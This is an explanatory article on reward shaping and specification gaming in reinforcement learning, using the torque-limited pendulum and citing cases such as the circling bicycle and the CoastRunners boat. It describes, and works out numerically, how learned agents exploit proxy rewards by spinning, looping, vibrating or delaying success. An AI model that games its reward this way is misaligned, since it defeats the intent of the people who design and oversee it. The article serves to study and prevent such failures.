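# Reward shaping and the gaming of proxy rewards in learned control

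## The swing-up task and the basic terms of reward design

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, usually called the agent, observes a system, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Reward design is the craft of writing the formula that produces the reward, and reward shaping is the common practice of adding terms to that formula to make learning easier. But the algorithm increases whatever total the formula yields, and a formula that seems to describe a task well can yield a high total for behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

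Pendulum swing-up is simple enough that a reader can check most of the reasoning by hand. A rod hangs from a motorised pivot, and the controller must raise it upright and keep it there with a motor too weak to lift it directly. *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control* (Åström and Furuta, 1996) reports that control laboratories have used inverted pendulums since the 1950s, first to teach the stabilisation of unstable systems and later for nonlinear control. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the problem as a test case.

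### The torque-limited pendulum

A standard version is the pendulum in Gymnasium, an open-source library of test environments. Two numbers describe its state: the angle $\theta$, which is zero when the rod is upright and $\pi$ when it hangs, and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$. The action is a torque $u$. The library's documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, gives the limits on torque and speed but no equation of motion. Moens, in *Pendulum*, a tutorial that rebuilds the environment in PyTorch, writes the equation out in discrete steps. In continuous form it is

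$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,u$$

These are the coefficients of a uniform rod, whose weight acts at half its length and whose moment of inertia about the pivot is $ml^2/3$. There is no friction.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Gravity $g$ | 10 m/s² |
| Mass $m$, length $l$ | 1 kg, 1 m |
| Torque limit | ±2 N m |
| Speed limit | ±8 rad/s |
| Time step | 0.05 s |
| Episode length | 200 steps (10 s) |
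| Start | any angle, speed between −1 and 1 rad/s |

With these constants the acceleration is $15\sin\theta + 3u$. At each step the simulator adds the acceleration times 0.05 to the velocity, clips the result to the speed limit, and moves the angle by the new velocity times 0.05.

At full torque the control term is 6, while the gravity term reaches 15 when the rod is horizontal. The motor can therefore hold the rod still only where the sine of its angle from hanging is at most 6/15, or 0.4, which is within about 24 degrees of hanging or upright. Between those two zones, a rod at rest falls whatever the motor does. Åström and Furuta find the same two zones for a pendulum driven by accelerating its pivot, with a width that depends on the pivot's maximum acceleration.

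Suppose a controller always pushes toward the goal. Starting from rest at the bottom, full torque in one direction lifts the rod to the 24-degree balance point, and momentum carries it on to about 49 degrees, where the work done by the motor equals the gain in potential energy. Then the rod falls back. If the motor keeps pushing upward during the fall, it removes exactly the energy it added, so the rod reaches the bottom with no speed and the cycle repeats, never taking the rod above about 49 degrees.

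The solution is to push in the direction the rod is already moving, even when that is away from upright. If the motor reverses at the 49-degree turning point, the rod swings through the bottom and up to about 122 degrees on the other side. After one more reversal, it has more than enough energy to reach the top. So the Gymnasium pendulum needs three swings from rest, and for much of that time the rod is moving away from upright. A motor with about 3.6 N m of torque could raise the rod to the top in a single swing, even though holding it horizontal takes 5 N m.

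### Swing-up without a learned policy

Engineers solved this problem without any reward function. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of course notes from MIT, builds the solution from the pendulum's energy. For the Gymnasium rod, with the zero placed at upright and at rest, the energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{6}\dot\theta^2 + 5(\cos\theta - 1)$$

which gives −10 joules when the rod hangs still. Differentiating, and substituting the equation of motion, makes the gravity terms cancel and leaves $\dot E = u\dot\theta$. Torque in the direction of motion adds energy, and torque against the motion removes it. A controller that steers the energy to zero can then use

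$$u = -k\,\dot\theta\,E$$

with $k$ positive and the result clipped to the torque limit. When the energy is too low, this pushes with the motion; when it is too high, the same formula brakes. Without clipping, the energy error obeys $\dot E = -k\dot\theta^2 E$, so it shrinks whenever the rod is moving.

When the rod hangs perfectly still, the formula gives zero torque forever. Tedrake solves this with a small nudge. Åström and Furuta instead use a switching law that applies full effort according to the sign of the energy error and the motion. They define the sign of zero as +1 so that the pendulum always starts.

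Reaching the right energy is not enough to keep the rod upright. A frictionless rod with exactly zero energy drifts up toward the upright position, but Tedrake points out that a small disturbance can send it through a full rotation before it returns. A different controller has to take over near the top. In a lecture on the same material, Tedrake switches to a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback law for keeping a system close to an equilibrium. With the Gymnasium motor, the switch has to come late, because more than 24 degrees from upright the motor has too little torque to keep even a stationary rod from falling.

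Åström and Furuta examined what happens when the swing-up is optimised for time, the obvious objective. The fastest strategy adds energy at the maximum rate and then removes the surplus at the maximum rate, so that the rod reaches the top with none left over. Along the way, the energy overshoots what the swing-up requires by 50% when the pivot can accelerate at twice gravity, and by 200% at five times gravity. Small errors in the model then leave a large excess or deficit at the top, so a specification that only minimised time would produce a fragile controller. For practical use, Åström and Furuta recommend energy control that aims 10–20% too high, followed by a catch near upright. This takes somewhat longer but tolerates modelling errors much better.

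The hand-built solution depends on someone noticing that energy is the quantity to control. Most control tasks have no such shortcut, which is the usual argument for learning a controller instead. The pendulum is a useful test of learning partly because the answer is already known, so it is easy to spot a learned controller that does something other than pump, catch and hold.

### The pendulum as a decision process

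Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The pendulum's state therefore consists of its angle and angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a horizontal rod may be rising or falling. Gymnasium gives the agent the cosine and sine of the angle rather than the angle, which avoids a jump from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ as the rod passes the bottom.

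A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The energy controller above is a policy written by hand. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

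A reward five seconds (100 steps) away counts for 37% of its value when $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 0.003% when $\gamma = 0.9$. At the lower $\gamma$, a swing-up that takes a few seconds is barely worth starting.

The value function of a policy gives the expected return from each state when following that policy. If the reward is 1 for every step spent upright, and the rod stays up indefinitely once it is there, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the upright state has a value of 100. A state from which the policy needs 60 steps to get there has a value of about 55. Two states with the rod at the same angle can have different values because its speed also matters. A rod passing the bottom at 7.75 rad/s has just enough energy to coast to the top, whereas a rod hanging still needs several swings to get there.

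An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible value from every state. Its value function $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The second term is what makes swinging away from the goal worthwhile. Driving the rod downward may earn less at this step, but it leads to a state with more energy and so a higher value.

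A policy is optimal only relative to a reward function and a $\gamma$. In Moens's pendulum code, the reward for each step depends on the angle and velocity before the torque takes effect, with a small penalty for the torque itself. In the extreme case of $\gamma = 0$, the optimal policy for the problem as written is therefore to apply zero torque in every state, which never drives the rod up.

### Kinds of reward

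A sparse reward is zero except in success states. The sparsest kind is a terminal reward, which is given only once, when the episode ends. For example, it might be 1 if the rod is upright at step 200 and 0 otherwise. A policy that reaches the top at step 199 then scores the same as one that has balanced the rod since step 60. If "upright" refers only to the angle, a policy also gets the full reward when the rod is just swinging past the top at step 200.

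A sparse-reward task can instead reward every successful step. *Pendulum* in CSuite, another collection of test environments, gives a reward of 1 near upright and 0 elsewhere. The return then counts time spent near the top, so arriving sooner and staying longer both raise it. The learner still gets no information from an attempt that never reaches the success region. How often this happens depends on where episodes begin. CSuite starts the rod hanging, while Gymnasium draws the starting angle at random, which puts roughly one start in eight within 24 degrees of upright. A sparse reward added to the Gymnasium task would therefore be much easier to find by chance than the same reward in CSuite.

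A dense reward varies at nearly every step. Gymnasium's own reward is dense and falls as the rod gets further from upright, moves faster or is driven with more torque. Even a very poor early policy receives different totals for different attempts, and the algorithm can learn from the differences.

A shaping term is added to an existing task reward. If the task reward is 1 per step near upright, a designer might add a small bonus for height, or for energy close to that of the upright position. The sum is dense, and in code it may look the same as a dense reward written as a single formula. However, the designer of a shaped reward can separate the task reward from the shaping term, and so can ask whether the term has changed which policy is best. A dense reward written as a single formula has no separate task reward to compare against.

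The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where B. F. Skinner and other behavioural psychologists used it for rewarding successive approximations to a behaviour that the animal would not produce unprompted. Trainers stopped rewarding each approximation once the animal had moved beyond it, but a fixed shaping term in a reward function keeps rewarding it throughout training.

### What the designer wants, what the agent optimises, and how to check

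The intended objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down. For swing-up, the objective is roughly for the rod to rise from wherever it starts and then stay up. There may also be unstated conditions, such as not damaging the motor.

The proxy reward is the formula that training optimises, used as a stand-in for that objective. All the rewards described above are proxies, including the sparse ones, because someone had to decide how close to upright counts as upright and whether speed matters. Energy control shows how much a good proxy can differ from the goal. The energy error is zero when the rod is balanced at the top, but also when it is swinging through the bottom at 7.75 rad/s. Control engineers solve this by adding a second controller. If a learning algorithm's reward depended only on the energy error, balancing the rod would earn no more reward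 than letting it swing at the same energy.

A success measure tests the intended objective and is kept separate from the training reward. For the pendulum, it could be the share of the last 100 steps in which the rod is within 10 degrees of upright and moving slower than 1 rad/s, averaged over episodes that start from hanging. This measure can also be incomplete. For example, it would not penalize a policy that balances the rod by switching the motor abruptly between its limits. It is still useful because the policy is not trained on it. Policy search finds and exploits errors in the reward function because doing so raises the return, but it does not select for policies that exploit errors in the success measure. If the return climbs during training while the success measure stays flat or falls, the designer has grounds to suspect the reward, which the return alone would not provide.

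## Swing-up reward functions compared

How much the return can differ from real success depends on the reward formula, and researchers have written several for swing-up. Some apply to the single pendulum, and others to two related machines, the cart-pole and the Acrobot. In the cart-pole, a motor pushes a cart along a track while a pole swings freely from a hinge on the cart. The Acrobot is a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links.

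Most of these formulas come from collections of benchmark tasks. Gymnasium has one for the pendulum and one for the Acrobot. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) wrote their own versions to compare learning algorithms in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) describe DeepMind's collection, the Control Suite, and its supporting software in *dm_control*. The other three come from work on particular algorithms. PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, learns a statistical model of the machine and uses that model to improve its controller. Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, needed a differentiable reward because their method sends gradients back through the simulator. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with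 Gaussian Smoothing*, used a reward full of jumps to test an algorithm meant to handle them.

In the table, $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $x$ the cart's position, $u$ the control, and $d$ the distance between the pole's tip and its target. $T$ is the suite's tolerance function, which equals 1 at the desired value and decreases away from it.

| Origin | Machine | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
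| Gymnasium | Pendulum | $-(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,u^2)$ |
| Xu and colleagues | Cart-pole | $-\theta^2 - 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 - 0.05\,x^2 - 0.1\,\dot x^2$ |
| Duan and colleagues | Cart-pole | $\cos\theta$, and −100 if the cart leaves the track |
| PILCO | Cart-pole | $-\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$ |
| Control Suite | Pendulum | 1 within 30° of upright, otherwise 0 |
| Control Suite | Cart-pole | $\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+T(x)}{2}\cdot\frac{4+T(u)}{5}\cdot\frac{1+T(\dot\theta)}{2}$ |
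| Gymnasium | Acrobot | −1 until the tip reaches a set height, which ends the episode |
| Duan and colleagues | Acrobot | Minus the distance from the tip to its target |
| Na and Lee | Pendulum | 0 to 8 by angle, up to 4 more for low speed near the top, and bonuses for holding still |

### How the reward changes with angle

Gymnasium's pendulum reward is the negative of a quadratic function, similar to the one a linear-quadratic regulator minimises when it catches a rod near the top. Squaring the angle makes the reward steepest at the bottom, where moving one degree away from hanging straight down changes it by 0.11 per step. The cosine reward is almost flat there, and the same movement changes it by 0.00015. Near upright the two have the same shape, since $1-\cos\theta$ is close to $\theta^2/2$ for small angles. The choice between them therefore matters mostly early in training, when the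 rod hardly leaves the bottom.

PILCO's cost saturates at 1 far from the target and drops only when the tip comes within a distance set by the width $\sigma$. Tilting the rod away from the bottom therefore earns practically nothing. For a one-metre rod and a $\sigma$ of 0.25 m, the cost is within a millionth of 1 when the rod is horizontal, 0.88 at 30 degrees from upright, and 0.22 at 10 degrees.

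A saturating cost suits PILCO, even though it seems a poor choice for a learner that needs guidance, because PILCO predicts a spread of possible future states and minimises the expected cost over that spread. Under a quadratic cost, the expected cost equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance, so uncertainty always counts against a plan. Under a saturating cost, the effect of uncertainty depends on where the rod is. Far from the target, a wider spread puts some probability inside the low-cost region and lowers the expected cost, which encourages actions whose outcomes the controller cannot yet predict well. Close to the target, a wider spread raises the expected cost, so the controller favours actions with more predictable outcomes.

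Whether rewards are positive or negative doesn't affect the ranking of policies if every episode has the same length, but it does matter when a policy can end an episode. On Duan and colleagues' cart-pole, a pole hanging motionless earns −1 per step, or −500 over a full episode of 500 steps. Driving the cart off the track stops these losses, so the formula needs a penalty of 100 for leaving the track. They train with $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the penalty just big enough, because hanging motionless to the end gives a discounted return of −99.3, while hanging and then leaving the track gives −100, no matter when the cart leaves. Without discounting, the same penalty would make an early exit better than hanging motionless to the end.

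### Adding terms or multiplying them

A swing-up reward usually has to favor a high pole, low speed, a cart near the middle and little motor effort. Gymnasium and Xu et al. add a penalty for each, and the weights set the trade-offs between them. With a weight of 0.1 on squared speed and 1 on squared angle, moving at 1 rad/s incurs the same penalty as tilting 18 degrees from upright.

Gymnasium's formula weights speed against angle in the same way everywhere, including at the bottom, where the designer probably does not want speed penalized. A rod needs to move at 7.75 rad/s there to coast to the top, and at that speed the penalty is 15.9 per step, compared with 9.87 for a rod that hangs still. The moment that matters most for getting up is therefore among the most heavily penalized in the swing.

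The Control Suite's answer is to multiply. Tassa and colleagues keep nearly all of the suite's rewards between 0 and 1, and build many of them from a function called tolerance. It takes a quantity and an interval, and returns 1 if the quantity lies inside the interval and 0 if it lies outside. A designer can also specify a margin $m$. The output then falls smoothly outside the interval and reaches a chosen value $v$ at distance $m$ from the edge. There are several curves to choose from, and the Gaussian one is

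$$T = v^{(\delta/m)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance outside the interval. With $v = 0.1$, the output is 0.1 at one margin and 0.0001 at two. If the interval shrinks to a single point, this is just one minus PILCO's cost. Some of the other curves reach exactly zero at the margin. Because each output lies between 0 and 1, Tassa and colleagues point out, so does any average or product of them.

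Averaging the four reward terms rewards an idle agent, while multiplying them does not. When the pole hangs still, the cart is centred and the motor is off, three of the four terms are fully satisfied, so an equal average gives 0.75. The product is 0 because the height factor $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ is 0 at the bottom. The product stays 0 there at any speed, so the agent can pump energy into the pole at the bottom without lowering its reward.

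In a plain product, one factor near zero brings the whole reward near zero. The suite's cart-pole formula, as defined in its source code, reduces this problem by giving the secondary factors a floor. Its speed term has a margin of 5 rad/s, so a pole that passes the top at 8 rad/s has a tolerance of only 0.003, which the formula converts to a factor of 0.501. The learner's first fast pass over the top therefore still earns about half the full reward, and slowing down roughly doubles it. The floors are 1/2, 4/5 and 1/2, so the reward for an upright pole is always at least 0.2.

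The common scale also makes results easier to interpret. Episodes in the suite last 1,000 steps, so every return falls between 0 and 1,000. Tassa and colleagues say that a perfect 1,000 is rarely achievable, but a score below 800 is certainly sub-optimal. They warn that it is easy to write a task that an agent can solve by an unexpected strategy, so they ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised each design until they were satisfied that at least one agent solved it correctly.

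### Thresholds, deadlines and stages

The suite's pendulum has the simplest formula in the table, a threshold on the rod's angle. A threshold needs no weights, but the designer still has to choose its width, and the right width depends on the motor. Tassa and colleagues give their pendulum a sixth of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. That motor can hold the rod still only within about 10 degrees of upright, so the agent cannot hold it at the edge of the 30-degree zone. Gymnasium's motor can hold the rod still up to 24 degrees from upright. Under the same rule, a policy that used a steady 1.7 N m to hold the rod at a 20-degree tilt would earn as much as one that balanced it.

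A narrower zone would exclude the propped rod but would be harder to find by chance. The suite's sparse cart-pole task uses a narrower zone. Its source code requires the pole to be within about 6 degrees of upright and the cart within 0.25 m of the centre.

Gymnasium's Acrobot gives a reward of -1 per step until the tip rises one link length above the pivot, which ends the episode. The best policy is therefore the fastest one. It doesn't need to balance, and the tip can cross the line at any speed without affecting the return. Åström and Furuta's swing-up also minimized time, which made it fragile. Duan and colleagues instead base the reward on the tip's distance from its target and never end the episode early, so their agent has to brake and stay up. The suite's two Acrobot tasks, one with a smooth reward and one with a sparse reward, also require balance. Results on "Acrobot swing-up" from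 the three collections therefore measure different skills.

The staged reward falls between a threshold and a dense formula. Na and Lee divide the angle from upright into bands. The rod earns 8 per step within 0.10 rad, 4 out to 0.25, 2 out to 0.50, 0.5 out to 1 rad, and nothing beyond. Within 0.25 rad it earns another 4 if it moves slower than 0.5 rad/s, or 2 if slower than 1 rad/s. It also earns bonuses of 20, 40 and 80 for staying slow and close to upright for 10, 30 and 60 consecutive steps.

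Na and Lee describe the bands as guidance for the swing-up, but the bands start only one radian (57 degrees) from upright, so a rod that begins at the bottom has to cover more than two thirds of the climb before it earns anything. The speed bonus, however, separates balancing from spinning much better than a bare threshold does. A balanced rod earns 12 per step before the hold bonuses, while a rod spinning at a constant 8 rad/s averages about 0.7.

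The pendulum's hold bonuses may be exploitable because Na and Lee don't specify that each is given only once per episode. They do set that limit for milestones in their versions of Mountain Car, Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, and for the first two they explain that an agent could otherwise collect the same milestone repeatedly by oscillating. If the pendulum's hold count restarts whenever the rod leaves the zone, a policy can hold for 60 steps, collect 140 points, briefly leave the zone and begin again. Leaving loses around 50 points in step rewards, so this would score higher than steady balancing. The bonuses also depend on the hold count, which the pendulum's angle and speed don't include. Unless the designer adds the count to the observation, two steps that look identical to the agent can differ in reward by 80.

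The jumps in the staged reward cause trouble for some algorithms. Na and Lee compared their smoothed method with DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to estimate the return of each action and then adjusts the policy along the slope of that estimate. The staged reward is flat except at its jumps. Over five training runs under that reward, DDPG averaged 1,798 with a standard deviation of 861, while the smoothed method averaged 2,182 with a standard deviation of 19. Under Gymnasium's original reward the two were close, at −150 and −157. These figures compare the algorithms under each reward, but they don't show which reward produces better swing-ups, because the two rewards use different scales. That comparison would need a separate success measure applied to both sets of policies.

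### Charging for control

Several reward functions penalise the agent for using its motor. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use optimal control theory in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* to work out how such a penalty changes the best controller. They consider a system whose state responds linearly to an action $a$ between −1 and 1. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which future reward increases with $a$ at a given moment. The best action then maximises $\lambda a - c(a)$, where $c$ is the penalty.

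With no penalty on control, the expression is linear in $a$, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. The best controller therefore pushes fully one way or the other, depending on the sign of $\lambda$, which is known as bang-bang control. If the penalty is $|a|$, the controller does nothing while $\lambda$ is between −1 and 1, and otherwise pushes fully. A penalty of $a^2$ puts the maximum at $a = \lambda/2$, so the push grows in proportion to $\lambda$ until it reaches the limit. The squared penalty, which Gymnasium uses, is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants smooth control near the top.

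The size of the control penalty matters as much as its form. At Gymnasium's weight, the penalty per step is 0.004 for full torque, compared with 9.87 for hanging still. The torque penalty is too small to discourage pumping, and mainly favours low torque once the rod is up, when the other terms are close to zero. The suite's cart-pole penalises force more heavily. Its control factor falls from 1 to 0.8 at full force, so a controller that always uses full force cannot score above 800 out of 1,000, however well it balances.

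Seyde and colleagues tested such controllers by taking several standard algorithms and replacing the usual policy, which can choose any force, with one limited to the two extremes. The restricted policies did about as well on most of the suite's tasks. On cart-pole swing-up, they raised and stabilised the pole but kept losing reward afterwards because they could not choose a small force. An unrestricted policy learned to use full force during the swing-up and almost none while balancing. But Seyde and colleagues also found that control penalties can hamper exploration in unrestricted policies, which is a drawback here because a weak motor has to push vigorously to raise the pole.

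### Four behaviours on one pendulum

The table gives the average reward per step under three of the formulas for four behaviours of the Gymnasium pendulum: hanging still with the motor off, leaning without moving at full torque, spinning at a constant 8 rad/s, and balancing. The values for the spin leave out the torque penalty.

| Behaviour | Quadratic | Cosine | Within 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging still | −9.87 | −1 | 0 |
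| Leaning at full torque | −7.46 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Spinning at 8 rad/s | −9.69 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Balancing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the hanging rod, the quadratic cost is $\pi^2$, or 9.87. The leaning rod rests 24 degrees from the bottom, or 2.73 rad from upright, so its cost is 7.45 for the angle plus 0.004 for the torque. For the spinning rod, the squared angle averages $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29, over a full turn, and the speed adds 6.4. The cosine of its angle averages zero, and the rod is inside the reward zone for 60 of every 360 degrees.

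Balancing scores highest by a wide margin under all three formulas, but the second-best behavior differs. On a scale where hanging scores 0 and balancing scores 1, leaning earns 0.24 under the quadratic reward, 0.04 under the cosine and nothing under the threshold. Spinning earns 0.02, 0.50 and 0.17, respectively.

The constant speed is a simplification that makes the quadratic reward look better than it is. Gravity slows a real rod on the way up, and this motor is too weak to compensate. If the motor pushes at full torque in the direction of the spin, the speed varies between about 6 and 8 rad/s, and the quadratic reward averages roughly −8.5. A rod that coasts with the motor off, passing the bottom at 8 rad/s, crosses the top at only 2 rad/s, so it spends longer there. It averages about −4.6 under the quadratic reward, 0.32 under the cosine and 1/3 under the threshold. The quadratic reward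 therefore ranks the fastest spin barely above hanging, but it ranks a coasting spin above leaning.

Leaning is a local optimum of the quadratic reward, so small changes to the behaviour lower the score even though a large change would greatly raise it. To get from leaning to balancing, the agent has to start swinging. A swing of 24 degrees to either side of the bottom averages about −8.4, a full point worse than leaning still at the same angle. Swinging scores as well as leaning only when the swings reach roughly 45 degrees on each side. Duan and colleagues describe the same problem in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, but the locally optimal policy drives to the point nearest the goal and stays there.

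Leaning for a whole Gymnasium episode would return about −1,490. The DDPG runs under the original reward averaged −150 with a standard deviation of 3, so those policies were not leaning. Gymnasium's random starting angles probably help learners avoid this trap, and a learner that always starts from the bottom would be more exposed to it.

The threshold reward avoids this trap because leaning scores zero. But hanging and every swing that stops more than 30 degrees short of upright also score zero, so the learner has no direction at first. For its object-moving tasks, the suite eases this problem by starting one episode in ten with the object already in the gripper or at the target. When the rod does reach the top, it will often be moving too fast to stop, but it still receives the reward as it passes through. A rod that keeps spinning collects between a sixth and a third of the full reward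 without ever balancing. Adding a speed limit of 1 rad/s to the success condition would exclude every spin described here, but the learner would then have to find a smaller set of states by chance before it received any reward.

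## Rewards that pay for looping, lingering or ending early

A spinning rod collects the threshold reward every time it passes through the zone. The return depends on the size of each reward, how often the agent can collect it, and what makes the rewards stop. A reward that looks sensible at every angle can therefore still give a high return to the wrong behavior.

A designer can usually tell which kind of fault is present by comparing the returns of the unwanted and intended behaviours. If the unwanted behaviour has the higher return, the intended one is no longer optimal, and better training will only produce the unwanted behaviour more reliably. If the intended behaviour still has the higher return, the learner is stuck in a local optimum, and more exploration or a different starting state may help it escape.

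### Progress bonuses and loops

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and they noted that the reward function rewarded this behaviour.

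The simplest formula with that property is

$$r = c\,\max(0,\; d - d')$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are the distances to the goal before and after the step. On a circle of radius $R$, with the goal far away, the bicycle gains $2R$ of distance on one half of the lap and loses it on the other half. A 50-metre circle therefore earns credit for 100 metres on each 314-metre lap, and the lost 100 metres cost nothing. With the goal 1 km away, riding straight there earns credit for 1,000 metres once. The circling bicycle needs about 3.1 km to earn the same, and then it keeps earning.

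This formula therefore changes the optimal policy if the agent has enough time and the reward for arriving is small. Riding straight towards the goal earns about three times as much per metre as circling around the start, so the best exploit is to ride almost to the goal and circle there. An agent that circles where it began has probably also got stuck in a local optimum.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote the bicycle account and reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a shaping bonus adds 3 to every step toward the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. The example has no discounting, so the agent can exceed any finite goal reward by going back and forth for long enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$,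 going back and forth is worth only about 50, so reaching the goal is better. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is worth about 500. Whether the bonus makes looping worthwhile can therefore depend on a discount factor that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tested a version of this in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent started in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the opposite corner, and received a bonus of 1 each time it chose to move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on. A decline while the learner is getting better at collecting reward suggests that the bonus changed the optimal policy, since a stuck learner would more likely have levelled off.

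The bonus in this grid depends on the action chosen, not on whether the agent moves. If a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, as is usual in grid worlds, an agent at the right-hand edge can press right forever and earn 1 per step. With the $\gamma$ of 0.99 that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, the discounted total is 100, so the last step to the goal is worth taking only if reaching the goal adds at least about 99 to the bonus.

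The second experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues used a cart-pole that starts with its pole upright, and added a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. Looping did little harm because the task was to keep going for as long as possible. They point out that the bonus still changed the optimal behavior, because a pole held perfectly upright never leans and so never earns it. A wobbling pole scores higher than a still one, but counting the steps survived does not distinguish them.

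The loop can be much smaller than a lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known shaping failures to the form of the added reward. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, lecture slides on their result, describes a soccer robot with a bonus for getting the ball. The robot vibrated against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tried to score. Suppose that a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, and that the robot can touch the ball every second step. With a bonus $b$ per touch and $\gamma = 0.99$, vibrating is worth

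$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50\,b$$

so a touch has to pay only 2% as much as a goal before vibrating beats scoring. A designer who set the bonus at a tenth of a goal might think it modest, and it would make vibrating worth five goals.

The score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, has the same fault, although it was part of the game and not added for training. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which counts targets hit along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

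The post gives no point values, but if every target scores the same, $N/3$ laps of the lagoon score as much as a race past $N$ targets. OpenAI also reports that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, so no amount of further training on this score would have favoured an ordinary race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) agree in *Specification gaming* that the optimal policy changed, but they describe the targets as a shaping reward. The distinction affects the remedy, because a designer can remove a shaping term and keep the task reward, but in CoastRunners the score was the only reward.

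A better-designed reward reduced the circling in the bicycle task but did not end it. Martin (2003), in the MIT memo *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, reports that Randløv's learned policies first reached the goal after 4,200 episodes and tended to ride in circles that drifted toward it, covering about 7 km to reach a point 1 km away. Martin also tried random policies, each a weighted sum of the state variables. Between 0.3% and 0.55% of them reached the goal consistently, and more than half of those took a path within 1% of the best reported length. A very simple controller could therefore ride directly to the goal. The remaining circling came from the training, but Martin's figures do not show how much of it was due to the reward and how much to the learning algorithm.

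### A progress bonus on the pendulum

Suppose we start with a sparse reward of 1 for each step the rod is within 30 degrees of upright, then add a bonus of $w$ times every increase in $\cos\theta$, with no penalty for decreases. A rod that rises to 24 degrees from the bottom and stays there gets the bonus once, on the way up, while a rod that keeps swinging gets it on every upswing. The bonus therefore gives the learner a reason to pump long before the rod reaches the top.

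A rod spinning at 8 rad/s turns 0.4 radians per step and completes a turn in about 15.7 steps. On each turn the cosine climbs from −1 to 1, which pays $2w$. Adding the sixth of a point per step that the spin already earned from the threshold gives

$$\frac{1}{6} + \frac{2w}{15.7}$$

per step, against 1 for balancing. Spinning wins once $w$ exceeds about 6.5.

Gymnasium's motor cannot quite hold that speed on the way up. At full torque a turn takes about 17 steps, which moves the break-even $w$ to about 7. A rod that coasts around with the motor off takes about 28 steps per turn and earns more than balancing once $w$ exceeds about 9. Discounting hardly changes the comparison, because these turns are short compared with the roughly 100-step horizon of $\gamma = 0.99$.

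The optimal policy changes well before that, however. A rod that rocks gently from side to side near the top stays inside the zone, so it keeps earning 1 per step, and each return to upright adds a small bonus. Any positive $w$ therefore makes rocking better than standing still, though rocking 10 degrees to each side takes about 12 steps per half-swing and adds only roughly $0.001w$ per step. With a $w$ of 1, the best policy is to balance with slight rocking, which many designers would accept, and spinning earns less than a third as much, but with a $w$ of 10 the best policy is to spin.

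If the reward function subtracts $w$ for each unit of height lost and adds $w$ for each unit gained, the height rewards over a full turn sum to zero before discounting. Ng and colleagues' theorem is based on this idea.

### Lingering before the finish

An agent can also exploit a reward by putting off success. Suppose that an episode ends when the agent succeeds, with a one-off bonus $B$, and that a shaped reward pays 0.9 per step for being close. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying close forever is worth

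$$\frac{0.9}{1 - 0.99} = 90$$

and so an agent offered a bonus of 50 does better to turn it down. Delaying success by one step earns 0.9 and shrinks the bonus by 1%, so waiting pays whenever $B$ is below 90.

A deadline doesn't remove the incentive to hover. If the agent can observe the time remaining, its best policy is to hover until the last step and then finish. With $\gamma$ raised to 0.999, the bonus needed to make finishing early worthwhile rises to 900, and without discounting no bonus is large enough. In all these cases the optimal policy has changed, so a learner that hovers has learned correctly.

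In the Gymnasium pendulum task, a height reward of $(1+\cos\theta)/2$ gives 0.96 per step for holding the rod 24 degrees from upright, a discounted return of about 96 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the episode ends with a bonus of 50 when the rod comes within 10 degrees of upright, the agent gets a higher return by holding the rod just outside that range than by succeeding.

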